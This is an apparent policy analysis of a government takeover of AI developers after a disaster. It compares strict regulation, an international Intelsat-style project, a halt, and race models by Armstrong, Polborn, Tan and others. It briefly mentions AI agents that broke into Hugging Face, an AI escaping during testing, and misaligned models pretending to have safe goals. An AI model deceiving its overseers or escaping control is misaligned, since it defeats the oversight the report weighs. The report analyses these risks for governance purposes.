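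Kokotajlo's argument also applies to private companies. He guessed in 2025 that developers usually told the public about a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. The secret project he describes is a private company working with the White House. A government could even make AI less secret by forcing the developers to publish their test results.

Under a takeover, criminal law would enforce secrecy. METR could publish its findings on the Hugging Face break-in, and a journalist could report the fears of staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. In a classified project, outsiders would need security clearances to investigate, and employees who described a dangerous model to a reporter could go to prison. California was able to sue OpenAI over the break-in, but suing a federal project would be much harder because the federal government is immune from most claims for damages unless it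 has agreed to accept them. Errors could therefore go uncorrected for longer while engineers built new systems on top of them.

### Innovation and free speech

The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, opposes both government ownership and milder forms of control, such as buying shares. Thierer's argument has little to do with coups or misaligned AI. He argues that nobody can know in advance which ideas and companies will succeed, so the country has to find out through competition. Some of today's leading AI firms were unknown to the public a few years ago, and officials choosing which companies to support would probably have overlooked them.

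He also expects companies to put their effort into pleasing politicians. The economist Alfred Kahn saw this at the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to set American airlines' routes and prices. Kahn concluded that the board was so committed to protecting the existing airlines that the only remedy was to abolish it, and he worked with Congress to do so.

Thierer's last objection concerns free speech. The Trump administration has used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. An official with similar influence over an AI developer could demand changes to its models' answers about an election or a war. Thierer quotes a warning from Greg Lukianoff, who runs a free-speech organization, that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself". The International Center for Law & Economics'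 *Don't Put the Government on the Cap Table* raises a similar worry about Trump's proposal to buy stakes in the companies that influence what Americans read and believe.

The innovation argument is weak when applied to existential risk. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might welcome a slower industry, although it might also produce fewer safety methods. The free speech argument matters more, because a government that controlled most people's main source of information could hide its failures and would be harder to vote out. But both arguments also count against strict licensing, which Thierer dislikes almost as much. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry, which might look inadequate to the public after a month of blackouts.

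### Fear, haste and blame

A disaster would make several of these dangers worse. After the blackout, the armed forces would want the best models immediately, to trace the attackers and protect what was left of the grid. Officials would find it hard to defend a three-month safety test while people were still without heating. Frightened legislators might grant the government powers without an end date, and anyone who objected would risk being blamed for the next attack.

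Haste would also affect the project's design. In a 2026 note, Forethought expects that if a private company leads the race to AGI, its government will intervene anyway, with a project "set up in haste" and without other countries. It gives this as a reason to start a government-led project early. Supporters of a takeover could make the same argument, but a takeover after a disaster would itself be hasty. A president could put officials in charge of the developers within days, while Congress might need months to set up an independent board to supervise them. By then, the project's leaders might be strong enough to resist the board.

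Many of those leaders would also have something to hide. Executives might have ignored warnings about the model that caused the disaster, and officials might have tested the same model and found nothing wrong. A merger would put both groups in one organization and give them control of the records that could show who was at fault. If the developer stayed private, victims could sue it and demand its internal documents. The federal government could ask a court to exclude the same documents as state secrets.

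Kokotajlo worries that leaders who expected to stand trial for reckless decisions might hesitate to give up power and could ask their AI systems how to avoid a trial.

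## The case for control without ownership, an international project or a halt

Many opponents of a national takeover also oppose letting the companies race. Some would keep the developers private but regulate them about as strictly as nuclear plants. Others want a group of democracies to build AGI together, and still others want every country to stop training more capable models. After a disaster, these plans would compete with a takeover for the attention of the same few politicians, who would probably choose from the plans already prepared.

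### Private companies under strict control

The Cairo Review predicts that the leading American developers will end up much like defence contractors. Investors would keep their shares, but some staff would need security clearances, the companies would have to report on their models, and the government's needs would come first in a crisis. This would be an advanced stage of soft nationalization and, according to the Review, would suit the American system better than government ownership.

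*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills of this kind that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three would override stricter state laws. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give the federal government a similar power but override state AI laws. Without such an override, a state such as California could still act against a developer that the federal regulator had grown too close to.

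Regulation would preserve several developers that could check one another. It would also require both a company and its government to approve a risky step, whereas a government project would need only the government's approval. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that AGI companies stay private, sell shares widely and accept government oversight. He said in a discussion of the proposal that it offers "something of a dual veto structure".

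Suppose a government and the company that built a dangerous model would each block it half the time. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is 75%, compared with 50% for the government alone. But a company can block only its own models. If four companies have equally dangerous models, the chance of stopping all four is only about 53%, so the companies' vetoes add very little to the government's.

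The companies would also still compete, so each would have a reason to do no more safety work than the rules required. Responsibility would be unclear too. The Cairo Review suggests that in June, cloud companies, developers, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised the decision to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 model without having settled who had the final say. A licensing law would settle who decides, but after a disaster the developer could still point out that the government had approved its model, and the regulator could reply that the developer had hidden a warning sign.

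A regulator's power would depend on the details of its mandate. OpenAI proposed a federal framework in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's critique, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), notes that the framework requires government testing before release but would not let the testers block a model. If the testers missed their deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. An understaffed testing office would therefore offer little protection.

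In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the one that American brokerage firms pay for to police their own industry. It would test models for up to 30 days before release, at first by agreement and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding with the practice that discredited credit-rating agencies in 2008, taking money from the companies whose debt they rated. They also warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Regulation could therefore create the same espionage risk as a merger.

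A disaster would probably make strict regulation easier to achieve than a takeover. The response to the July break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence for this, because the sponsors of the resulting House bill sought power over private companies rather than ownership of them. The bipartisan bill would allow the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to turn off a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

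Such a power is little use without people who can tell when to use it, and most experts in testing frontier models work for the developers. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want a new profession of evaluators with stable careers outside the companies. They would also make developers commit to several years of funding and model access in a single agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. The access would cover models a company uses only internally, which a rule about releases could miss. Before the first classified test results arrived, officials would also need to decide how to handle them.

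Even a well-staffed regulator might not know which models to block. Barnett and Scher argue that a treaty cannot yet forbid misaligned AI while letting progress continue, because nobody can reliably tell which systems are misaligned. A domestic licensing system would have the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues accept that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. They propose supervising how a company works and monitoring its models continuously, instead of certifying each model once, and describing early results as provisional. A stricter regulator could refuse a licence whenever the evidence was unclear, but if it stayed unclear for years, licensing would amount to a halt in one country.

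### An international project

An American takeover would leave one government in charge of the most powerful models. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill tries to keep the advantages of a single project without that concentration of power. He bases his design on Intelsat, the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted partners, partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the founding agreements gave the United States most of the votes but left its allies some influence.

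| | Intelsat under its 1964 agreements | MacAskill's AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| US share of the votes | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | 52% |
| Important decisions | US votes plus 12.5% from other members | Two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding countries |
| Technical work | Companies under contract, managed by a US company | One or more AI companies under contract |
| First agreements replaced | 1973 | Within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner |

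The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to do so.

The United States could make everyday decisions alone, but it would need the agreement of five of the other eight founders to choose the company that builds the models, set limits on the models' values, deploy a model or release its weights. To make it hard for the United States to ignore the other founders, the leaders of every founding country would have kill switches for the project's data centres. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them required the consent of two-thirds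 of the founding countries.

Members would need the project's approval to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ calculations. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests a narrower monopoly, covering only training runs above that threshold that aim to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce technologies that could cause a catastrophe, such as engineered pathogens. MacAskill singles out AI research because fully automating it could set off an intelligence explosion, leaving people little time between models that are easy to control and superintelligence that isn't.

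Private companies could still train large models for cancer screening or forecasting. Only a handful of companies could afford training runs above the threshold, so the project could place supervisors inside each one. It would be hard to decide which models to permit, however, because a model that is good at programming in general can also help with AI research. MacAskill also worries that outsiders could modify a permitted model to give it forbidden abilities.

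He expects the project to lower the risk mainly by giving its leaders time. Without a close competitor, they could pause for a few months during an intelligence explosion, which he thinks could be hugely valuable. A group of democracies would also be less likely than one country to create a dictatorship, because each member would fear domination by the others and insist on checks.

MacAskill holds these views tentatively and says that many of the details are surely wrong. He worries that such an unusual organization would make slow or poor decisions and would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. Intelsat is an imperfect guide because AGI has far more important military uses than communications satellites did. But the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, which may help the plan. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten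 to withhold the machines that make advanced chips.

A disaster could make a shared project more popular, but a takeover would still be much easier to arrange. Congress authorized the American side of Intelsat in August 1962, but the partners did not sign their first agreements until 1964. Partly because such agreements take time, MacAskill has already drafted a treaty in plain English, so that a good design exists if some event suddenly changes political opinion. The allies would also need to agree on their demands in advance, and engineers would need to get the kill switches working before the project's models became too valuable to share.

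A smaller first step might be an international convention. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) outlines one that would begin when AI reached agreed levels of capability. The United States would pause frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties. A president could use the same procedure after a disaster, though the Intelsat negotiations took much longer than a month.

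It is also doubtful that the United States would respect the other founders' votes in an emergency. Half of the data centres would be on American territory, and American officials could get a chance to copy the model weights, since the project would have to unlock them to use its models. MacAskill includes the kill switches to deter this, but they would work only if those officials could not disable them first. Even so, a government that seized a shared project would have to break a treaty and might lose its chip suppliers, obstacles it would not face if it already owned the project.

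### A halt

MacAskill's project would eventually build superintelligence. Barnett and Scher think nobody knows how to do this safely and that learning how may take decades. They want an international halt to frontier development until people have learned how, although work on narrow systems, such as AI for biology and medicine, could continue.

They do not expect governments to agree to this now. They are first asking for an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring equipment that governments would need if they decided to stop dangerous AI work worldwide. They argue that even people who don't fear misaligned AI should want one, because the same monitoring would help keep dangerous models away from terrorists.

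Barnett and Scher don't think a US national project racing for superintelligence would be an acceptable substitute. They list seven ways it could fail. China could overtake it, or terrorists could obtain its models. A rival could respond to its progress with war or sabotage. The project could run out of chips or useful ideas. Its models could be misaligned, or could fail to give the United States a decisive advantage. Finally, its leaders could abuse their power or be unable to use it well. If the project had an independent 90% chance of avoiding each failure, it would avoid all seven only about 48% of the time. Not every failure would be a catastrophe, though, and from Barnett and Scher's point of view it would be good if the project ran out of ideas.

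Barnett and Scher worry most about misalignment, which a merger would do little to prevent. Bringing the country's researchers together would not let them see what goals a model had acquired in training, and an advanced model with dangerous goals could convincingly pretend to have safe ones. If the project kept building more capable models, it could eventually build one that nobody could control, and which country owned that model would make no difference. Barnett and Scher therefore think an American victory in a race to superintelligence would be about as bad as a Chinese one.

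This argument is much weaker for someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy. Hadshar and Davidson estimate the danger to be lower, so they would see less reason to give up decades of progress. Barnett and Scher also acknowledge that a national project could make a halt easier, because officials would have fewer developers to stop. The project's leaders could even redirect it to building the technology that a halt requires. But they would have to notice the danger in time and then give up the power the project had brought them.

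Governments might also wait too long. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers a treaty that would ban training runs above a certain size, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that would undermine the limit. People could still use existing models. The plan is practical only while training dangerous models takes a great many chips, because a country can hide a few chips much more easily than 100,000.

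That condition may not last. According to the estimates Barnett cites, better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, training it in the same time two years from now would take about 11,000 chips at the slower rate and about 28 at the faster one. Inspectors could probably find most groups of 11,000 chips but could not find every group of 28. Smuggling and ordinary sales are also spreading chips to more places.

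Creating a dangerous model would be even harder to undo. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly, help to build a model that would, or be modified to do either. A model that took 100,000 chips to train might run on only a few, and developers make many copies during training. No known method would let one country prove to another that it had deleted them all. Once such a model existed, governments would have to monitor how people used much smaller groups of chips, as well as who was training new models. If the unreleased models that worry staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are already this dangerous, it may be too late for the simpler version of the treaty.

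A takeover could therefore make a later halt either easier or harder. A government that stopped training as soon as it took over would control the country's largest groups of chips and could open them to inspection. A national project that kept training might create a model whose deletion nobody can verify. If the armed forces ran it in secret data centres, they would also be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors in.

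Barnett thinks governments should prepare early for a halt to AI development, because nobody will be able to tell when they are about to lose the ability to impose one. He recommends several measures, none of which would stop anyone from training a model today. Governments would require new AI chips to report their location and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They would also keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few countries and put inspectors inside AI companies, and the United States and China would exchange information about their data centres.

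After a disaster, a short American pause might be easier to arrange than a takeover, because officials would only have to stop training, not buy or run the companies. Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States could pause first and use any technological lead to negotiate with China. The sacrifice would show that the United States was serious. A lasting international halt would be harder to achieve than a takeover, because it needs China's consent. If Americans blamed China for the disaster, an agreement might become impossible.

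Governments might also draw the wrong lesson from the disaster. Barnett and Scher warn that people interpret the same evidence about AI very differently, and that governments might fix only the weakness that had just caused harm. After the blackout, for example, Congress could pay for better power grid defences without restricting frontier training.

Despite deep distrust, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites under the START arms-control treaties. Barnett cites this in reply to the many people who doubt that rival powers would ever accept the inspections a halt requires. AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear weapons, because the same chips have many harmless uses, and harder to give up, because it is so useful to businesses and armies.

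Others fear that a government able to monitor all large-scale computing could use that power to control its citizens. Barnett and Scher answer that countries enforcing the same rules on one another would be less likely to abuse them than a single country that had won a race and imposed a halt on everyone else. But they accept that decades of central control over computing power would still carry a major risk of authoritarian rule.

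## Whether fewer developers would mean a lower risk

Supporters of a takeover expect developers with fewer rivals to be more careful, because a company can lose customers by being cautious, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. Economists and other researchers have examined this idea with game theory, specifying what each developer wants and working out what it would do if every other developer reasoned the same way. In most of their models, the risk is lower with fewer developers. But in one model two competitors are more dangerous than five, and in another a merger does not reduce the risk if it makes the remaining developers hostile enough to each other.

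None of the models includes a government takeover or a disaster that prompts one. These events would matter by changing the models' inputs, such as the number of developers, how much each one fears losing, and how dangerous they believe AI to be. The catastrophe in the models is the later, far worse event that a takeover is supposed to prevent.

### Winning by cutting safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s.

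Two other numbers describe the race. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, so it doesn't care who wins if e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe if e is 1. The other number, m (the Greek letter mu in the paper), measures how much capability matters. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and m, so when m is small, a team can gain more by cutting safety than by being more capable.

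Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, x. This raises its chance of winning by x/m. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, so the expected gain is x × s × e/m. The cost is that its own AI becomes less safe, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The expected cost is therefore x/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, which gives:

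safety = m/(e × n)

risk of catastrophe = 1 − m/(e × n)

These formulas apply when m is smaller than e × n. Otherwise every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

With m = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 80% with five teams and 50% with two. A single team has no competitors, so it chooses complete safety. Adding teams raises the risk because each team becomes less likely to win, and therefore less likely to suffer from its own shortcuts on safety.

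### From five companies to two national projects

The fall from 80% to 50% depends on enmity staying the same. A government takeover could easily raise it. The head of an AI company would lose money and status if a competitor won, but would probably much prefer that to a catastrophe. A general in charge of a national project might consider a rival country's victory almost as bad as a catastrophe, especially if that country seemed responsible for the disaster that led to the takeover.

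Suppose that five companies with an enmity of 0.4 become two national projects with an enmity of 1. The product e × n is 2 both before the mergers (0.4 × 5) and after them (1 × 2), so the risk stays at 50%. If enmity rose only to 0.7, the risk would fall to about 29%. If three national projects emerged instead of two, with an enmity of 1, the risk would rise to about 67%.

The enmity values here are invented, but in this calculation, going from five developers to two lowers the risk only if enmity rises to less than two and a half times its original level. The effect of a real merger would therefore depend partly on how much it intensified the rivalry between the United States and China.

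The results also change if the teams know more about one another. The following figures use the paper's formulas with m = 1.

| What each team knows | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.4 | Two teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 83% | 68% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 83% | 60% | 67% |

When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and the risk depends on its lead. The runner-up could overtake only by cutting its safety level below the leader's by more than the lead, and at some point the extra danger outweighs the benefit of winning. The leader can therefore choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, e, up to complete safety, without tempting the runner-up to overtake. The lead tends to be bigger with two teams than with five, which lowers the risk. But higher enmity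 means the leader needs a bigger lead to be equally safe. In this example the second effect is larger, so the risk rises from 60% to 67%.

A merger could also increase the leader's lead by combining its staff and chips with those of other companies. The model leaves this out, because a merged team's capability is as random as any other team's. But under the model's rule for the leader's safety, a company with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4 would choose a safety level of 50%. If a merger raised the lead to 0.6 and the enmity to 1, the national project would choose 60%. The merger would make the leader safer despite the greater enmity, because the lead would have grown proportionally more than the enmity.

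In the model, having more teams can lower the risk even if enmity does not change. This happens when skill matters much more than shortcuts and each team knows only its own capability. Only the weakest teams then take risks, and with five teams the winner is unlikely to be a weak one. With m = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk is about 0.5% with five teams and 2.1% with two. Merging five teams into two would therefore roughly quadruple the risk, although it would still be low.

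### How much rivals should know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with m = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50% if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, and 67% if both know both teams' capabilities. This would be an argument for secrecy, and perhaps for putting frontier work in a classified project.

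A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found that information can raise or lower the risk. In the 2013 model, the leading team always wins, however small its lead, while the later paper lets a team that is slightly behind win by luck. If two developers learn that they are far apart, neither has much reason to cut safety, because a small cut is unlikely to change the result. If they learn that they are close, both may cut safety to get ahead. When small leads are highly decisive, close races are more dangerous, and the risk is higher if everyone's capability is public than if each developer knows only its own. When luck plays a larger part, public knowledge lowers the risk.

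The later paper also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a catastrophe. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each developer is tempted to rely on the other's efforts. A national project would therefore gain less safety by slowing down if a careless foreign developer could still cause a catastrophe after losing the race.

### Danger that a lone developer cannot remove

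In the 2013 model, any team can choose to make its AI completely safe, which Barnett and Scher think no developer can yet do. If even an AI built with every precaution had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the teams would still choose the same safety levels, because the added danger would reduce what a team gains by winning and what it loses by taking shortcuts in the same proportion. With m = 1 and e = 1, the risk would be 84% with five teams, 60% with two and 20% with one. If the unavoidable danger were 70%, the figures would be 94%, 85% and 70%. Merging five developers into two would then lower the risk by only nine percentage points, and even a worldwide monopoly would probably cause a catastrophe if it built the AI.

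Other omissions also make a monopoly look safer than it might be. A lone team in the model has no reason to hurry because it gains nothing from finishing early, but a real government might want powerful AI before an election or a war. The model also counts any safe AI as a success for the team that built it, so it leaves out the danger that the winner will use the AI to establish a permanent dictatorship. The teams choose their safety levels only once, so they cannot learn from an earlier, smaller disaster.

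### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In the 2013 model, the only drawback of safety for a team is that it makes the team less likely to win the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives each company limited resources to divide between speed and safety. Using more of them on speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while using more on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

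If more companies share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Consolidation would move resources back towards safety. This result supports the case for a merger more directly than the 2013 model does, because a merger after a disaster would leave roughly the same chips and researchers in fewer organizations.

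The effect of adding resources is more complicated. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size below which companies expect to benefit from AGI even after allowing for the danger. Above that size, companies expect AGI to do them more harm than good but race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it might as well compete and hope to win.

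Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous in a market above the critical size, but less dangerous in a smaller one, where the companies put enough of the extra resources into safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

This matters because, after a disaster, a government might choose between merging developers and rationing their chips, or do both. If a merger left only a few developers, a strict cap on computing power could delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrived. The delay might still be worthwhile if governments used it to prepare, or if outside researchers made progress on safety, but the cap would not make the developers more careful.

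Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider a government project that puts safety before speed. According to UChicago Harris, such a project could lower the danger because it might reach AGI first and more safely, and because its caution could encourage private companies to slow down too. A private company that convincingly committed to spending more on safety could have a similar effect, because its rivals should respond by slowing down.

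These benefits come from the project's preference for safety, not from public ownership. A government that wanted to win regardless of the risk would add another fast competitor, probably a rich one. The model assumes this caution, so it provides no evidence that a real state project would be cautious. The public project would also compete with private companies instead of replacing them. After a full merger, a cautious government project would have no domestic private developers left to influence, though it might still influence foreign ones.

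### Why two competitors could be the worst number

Polborn, who helped build that model, had reached a different result a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). That paper found that one developer is safer than several, but that two are more dangerous than any larger number. If this is right, merging five companies into two national projects would raise the risk even if the projects were no more hostile than the companies were.

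Each developer in this model decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but if any developer loosens them beyond some unknown point, a catastrophe hits everyone. Otherwise, developers with more competitive technology are more likely to win the prize.

Polborn works through a case in which the danger rises steadily as restrictions loosen. Let v be the value of the prize compared with the harm of a catastrophe, and let a measure how decisive an advantage in strength is. In the safest outcome that the developers could sustain, the risk is:

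risk = 1/[1 + (n²/(n − 1)) × (1 + v/n)/(a × v)]

Suppose the prize is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, so v = 0.1. If an advantage is very decisive, with a = 30, the risk is 32% with five developers and 42% with two. If a = 3, the risk is about 4.5% with five and 6.7% with two.

A developer that is level with its rivals gains less from a small advantage when it has more of them. With n developers, the gain is proportional to (n − 1)/n², which is 0.25 for two developers and 0.16 for five. The harm a developer suffers from a catastrophe barely changes, because it suffers the full harm regardless of how many others do. Developers are therefore more careful when there are more of them, as long as none values winning more than avoiding a catastrophe.

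Armstrong and colleagues reach a different result because a team in their model suffers from its own safety shortcuts only if it wins. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it worries less about the safety of its own AI. In Polborn's model, a developer can cause a catastrophe without winning. This fits an AI system that escapes during testing, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. The Armstrong model better fits a race in which only the first superintelligence is dangerous and all other projects stop once it exists.

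In Polborn's model, the developer that most wants to win sets the level of danger for everyone, because the others loosen their restrictions to keep up. A takeover that put this developer under more careful managers could therefore lower the risk, but one that gave control to people who cared much more about winning would raise it. With a = 3, the risk would rise from 4.5% to about 23% if two national projects replaced five companies and the more eager project valued victory at 0.5 instead of 0.1.

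Another, worse outcome is that every developer abandons its restrictions. If one developer is already taking the greatest possible risk, the others gain no safety by holding back, so they abandon their restrictions too. Polborn's formula assumes that developers avoid this outcome. Two projects might find it easier than five companies to agree to avoid it, and the calculation leaves out this possible advantage of merging.

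### Whether a disaster would deter the competitors

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that if the winner takes everything, a serious AI disaster would probably not by itself frighten developers into slowing down, although many people expect it to.

Two players are each deciding whether to deploy AGI first. AGI is worth V if it is safe, which has probability p. If it isn't, a catastrophe costs each player D. The leader also pays an investment cost, I. If the loser gets none of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

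leader = p × V − (1 − p) × D − I

follower = −(1 − p) × D

The loss from a catastrophe, D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better for the player whenever p × V is greater than I, no matter how large D is.

Suppose that p = 50%, V = 8, I = 1 and D = 10. The leader expects to lose 2 and the follower expects to lose 5, so both players want to lead even though deploying AGI is a bad bet. Now suppose that a smaller disaster convinces them that a catastrophe would be twice as bad (D = 20). The leader now expects to lose 7 and the follower 10. Leading is still better by 3, so neither player slows down.

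With these numbers, a player prefers leading to following when AGI is worth more than 2, but expects to gain from deploying it only when it is worth more than 12. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". After the disaster, its upper limit rises from 12 to 22, so a greater fear of catastrophe widens the range in which players choose to lead even though they expect to lose from deploying AGI.

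A disaster could even speed up the race. If each player believes that its own AI is more likely to be safe, it has another reason to go first, which is to stop a more dangerous rival from doing so. This added incentive equals D multiplied by the supposed difference in safety. If that difference is ten percentage points, a disaster that doubles D from 10 to 20 raises the incentive from 1 to 2. The leaders of a new national project might well think this way about a foreign competitor.

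Tan assumes that the smaller disaster changes only the players' estimate of D. The disaster might also convince them that their own AI is less likely to be safe. If p fell from 50% to 25%, AGI would have to be worth more than 4, rather than 2, for leading to be attractive. This would deter some players, but not those who think that AGI is worth far more than it costs to build.

The disaster would slow the race more if governments responded by reducing the winner's gain or penalizing unsafe deployment. A government could make developers deposit a large sum that they would lose if they deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. To restrain a developer fully, the deposit would have to be twice each developer's loss from a catastrophe, which nobody could pay if the catastrophe were human extinction. A smaller deposit would still help. Governments could also make the winner share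 the gains from AGI. If the loser received a quarter, AGI would have to be worth twice as much as it would without sharing before a developer wanted to go first. If the two shared the gains equally, neither would benefit from rushing.

A merger is an extreme form of prize-sharing among the companies that join it. Merging OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, could end the race between them because both would belong to the same project. It would not change the payoffs in a race between that project and a foreign one, unless their governments also agreed to share the benefits.

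### When two competitors would agree to slow down

Tan's result depends on the assumption that waiting cannot prevent a catastrophe, because the other player will deploy AGI anyway. In other models, caution by one side can lead the other to be cautious too. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the research institute RAND, studied a choice made before the race begins. As Tan describes their model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that existential risks could create conditions for cooperation between two states.

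In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed, g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the leading company's AI is no more advanced than safety knowledge allows. Once it gets ahead, a catastrophe that would end both companies' profits becomes possible, and the danger may grow as the gap widens.

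Let h measure how dangerous it is for both companies to race, as a rate of catastrophe over time. Let a be the rate at which a company's profits grow as its own AI improves, and b the rate at which they shrink as its rival's AI improves. Fudenberg and Koh find three possibilities:

- If h is below (1 − g) × (a − b), both companies race.
- If h is between (1 − g) × (a − b) and (1 − g) × a, they might both race or both keep pace with safety knowledge.
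- If h is above (1 − g) × a, keeping pace is stable and a permanent race is not.

For example, if a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the companies race when h is below 0.5, and a permanent race is unstable when h is above 1. If safety knowledge advances faster, at g = 0.9, these thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because a company gives up less growth by waiting for it.

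In this model, a disaster could slow the race by convincing companies that h is higher than they had thought. If h is in the middle range, each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Neither wants to slow down alone and lose its lead, but both would be better off slowing down together. A government might then only need to coordinate a pause, which the companies would have good reasons to continue. This would be much less drastic than merging them.

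Secrecy can make a pause harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also study companies that see each other's models only after a delay. A long delay lets a cheating company build a large lead before its rival can respond. If the danger is in the middle range and stays limited as the companies get further ahead of safety, a pause lasts only if the delay is short enough. If h is at least (1 − g) × a, a pause can last however long the delay is. A classified national project would probably lengthen the delay, so a takeover that left two secret projects could make a pause less likely than it was between two companies.

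The model has only two competitors, so it can't show whether merging five companies into two would help. It does show that two competitors can stop racing before they go too far, but this result depends on both knowing how far they can safely go. After a real disaster, they might disagree about how dangerous the next AI system would be, and each could sincerely accuse the other of going too fast.

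### A common speed limit

A merger might also be unnecessary if a government could make every developer slow down together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing companies and compares a race with a common rule that slows them all. The model begins when AI can automate software engineering for AI research and ends when AI surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Racing companies reach that point in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the chance falls to 4.1%.

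This rule is much stricter than an ordinary safety regulation. In the model, racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research. Halving that share would lengthen the journey only from 18 months to about 22, because the companies' total computing power keeps growing. By Gan's formula, they would have to spend less than 0.1% of their computing power on capability research to lengthen it to 69 months, so the rule would at first be close to the halt that Barnett and Scher want.

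Delay lowers the risk in the model because safety research continues in the meantime. A year of this research at the usual level reduces the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would not help and could increase the risk, because people would spend longer with dangerous systems. The 18 months and the 75% come from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan uses them as assumptions, not as estimates of the real danger.

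Gan's results also suggest that fewer companies would mean less risk. If the industry's total danger at a given level of research does not depend on the number of companies, each company races harder as more enter. If each company instead adds its own danger, companies may race less hard as more enter, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Much of the pressure to race comes from competition for commercial leadership, which a merger would end among the merged companies.

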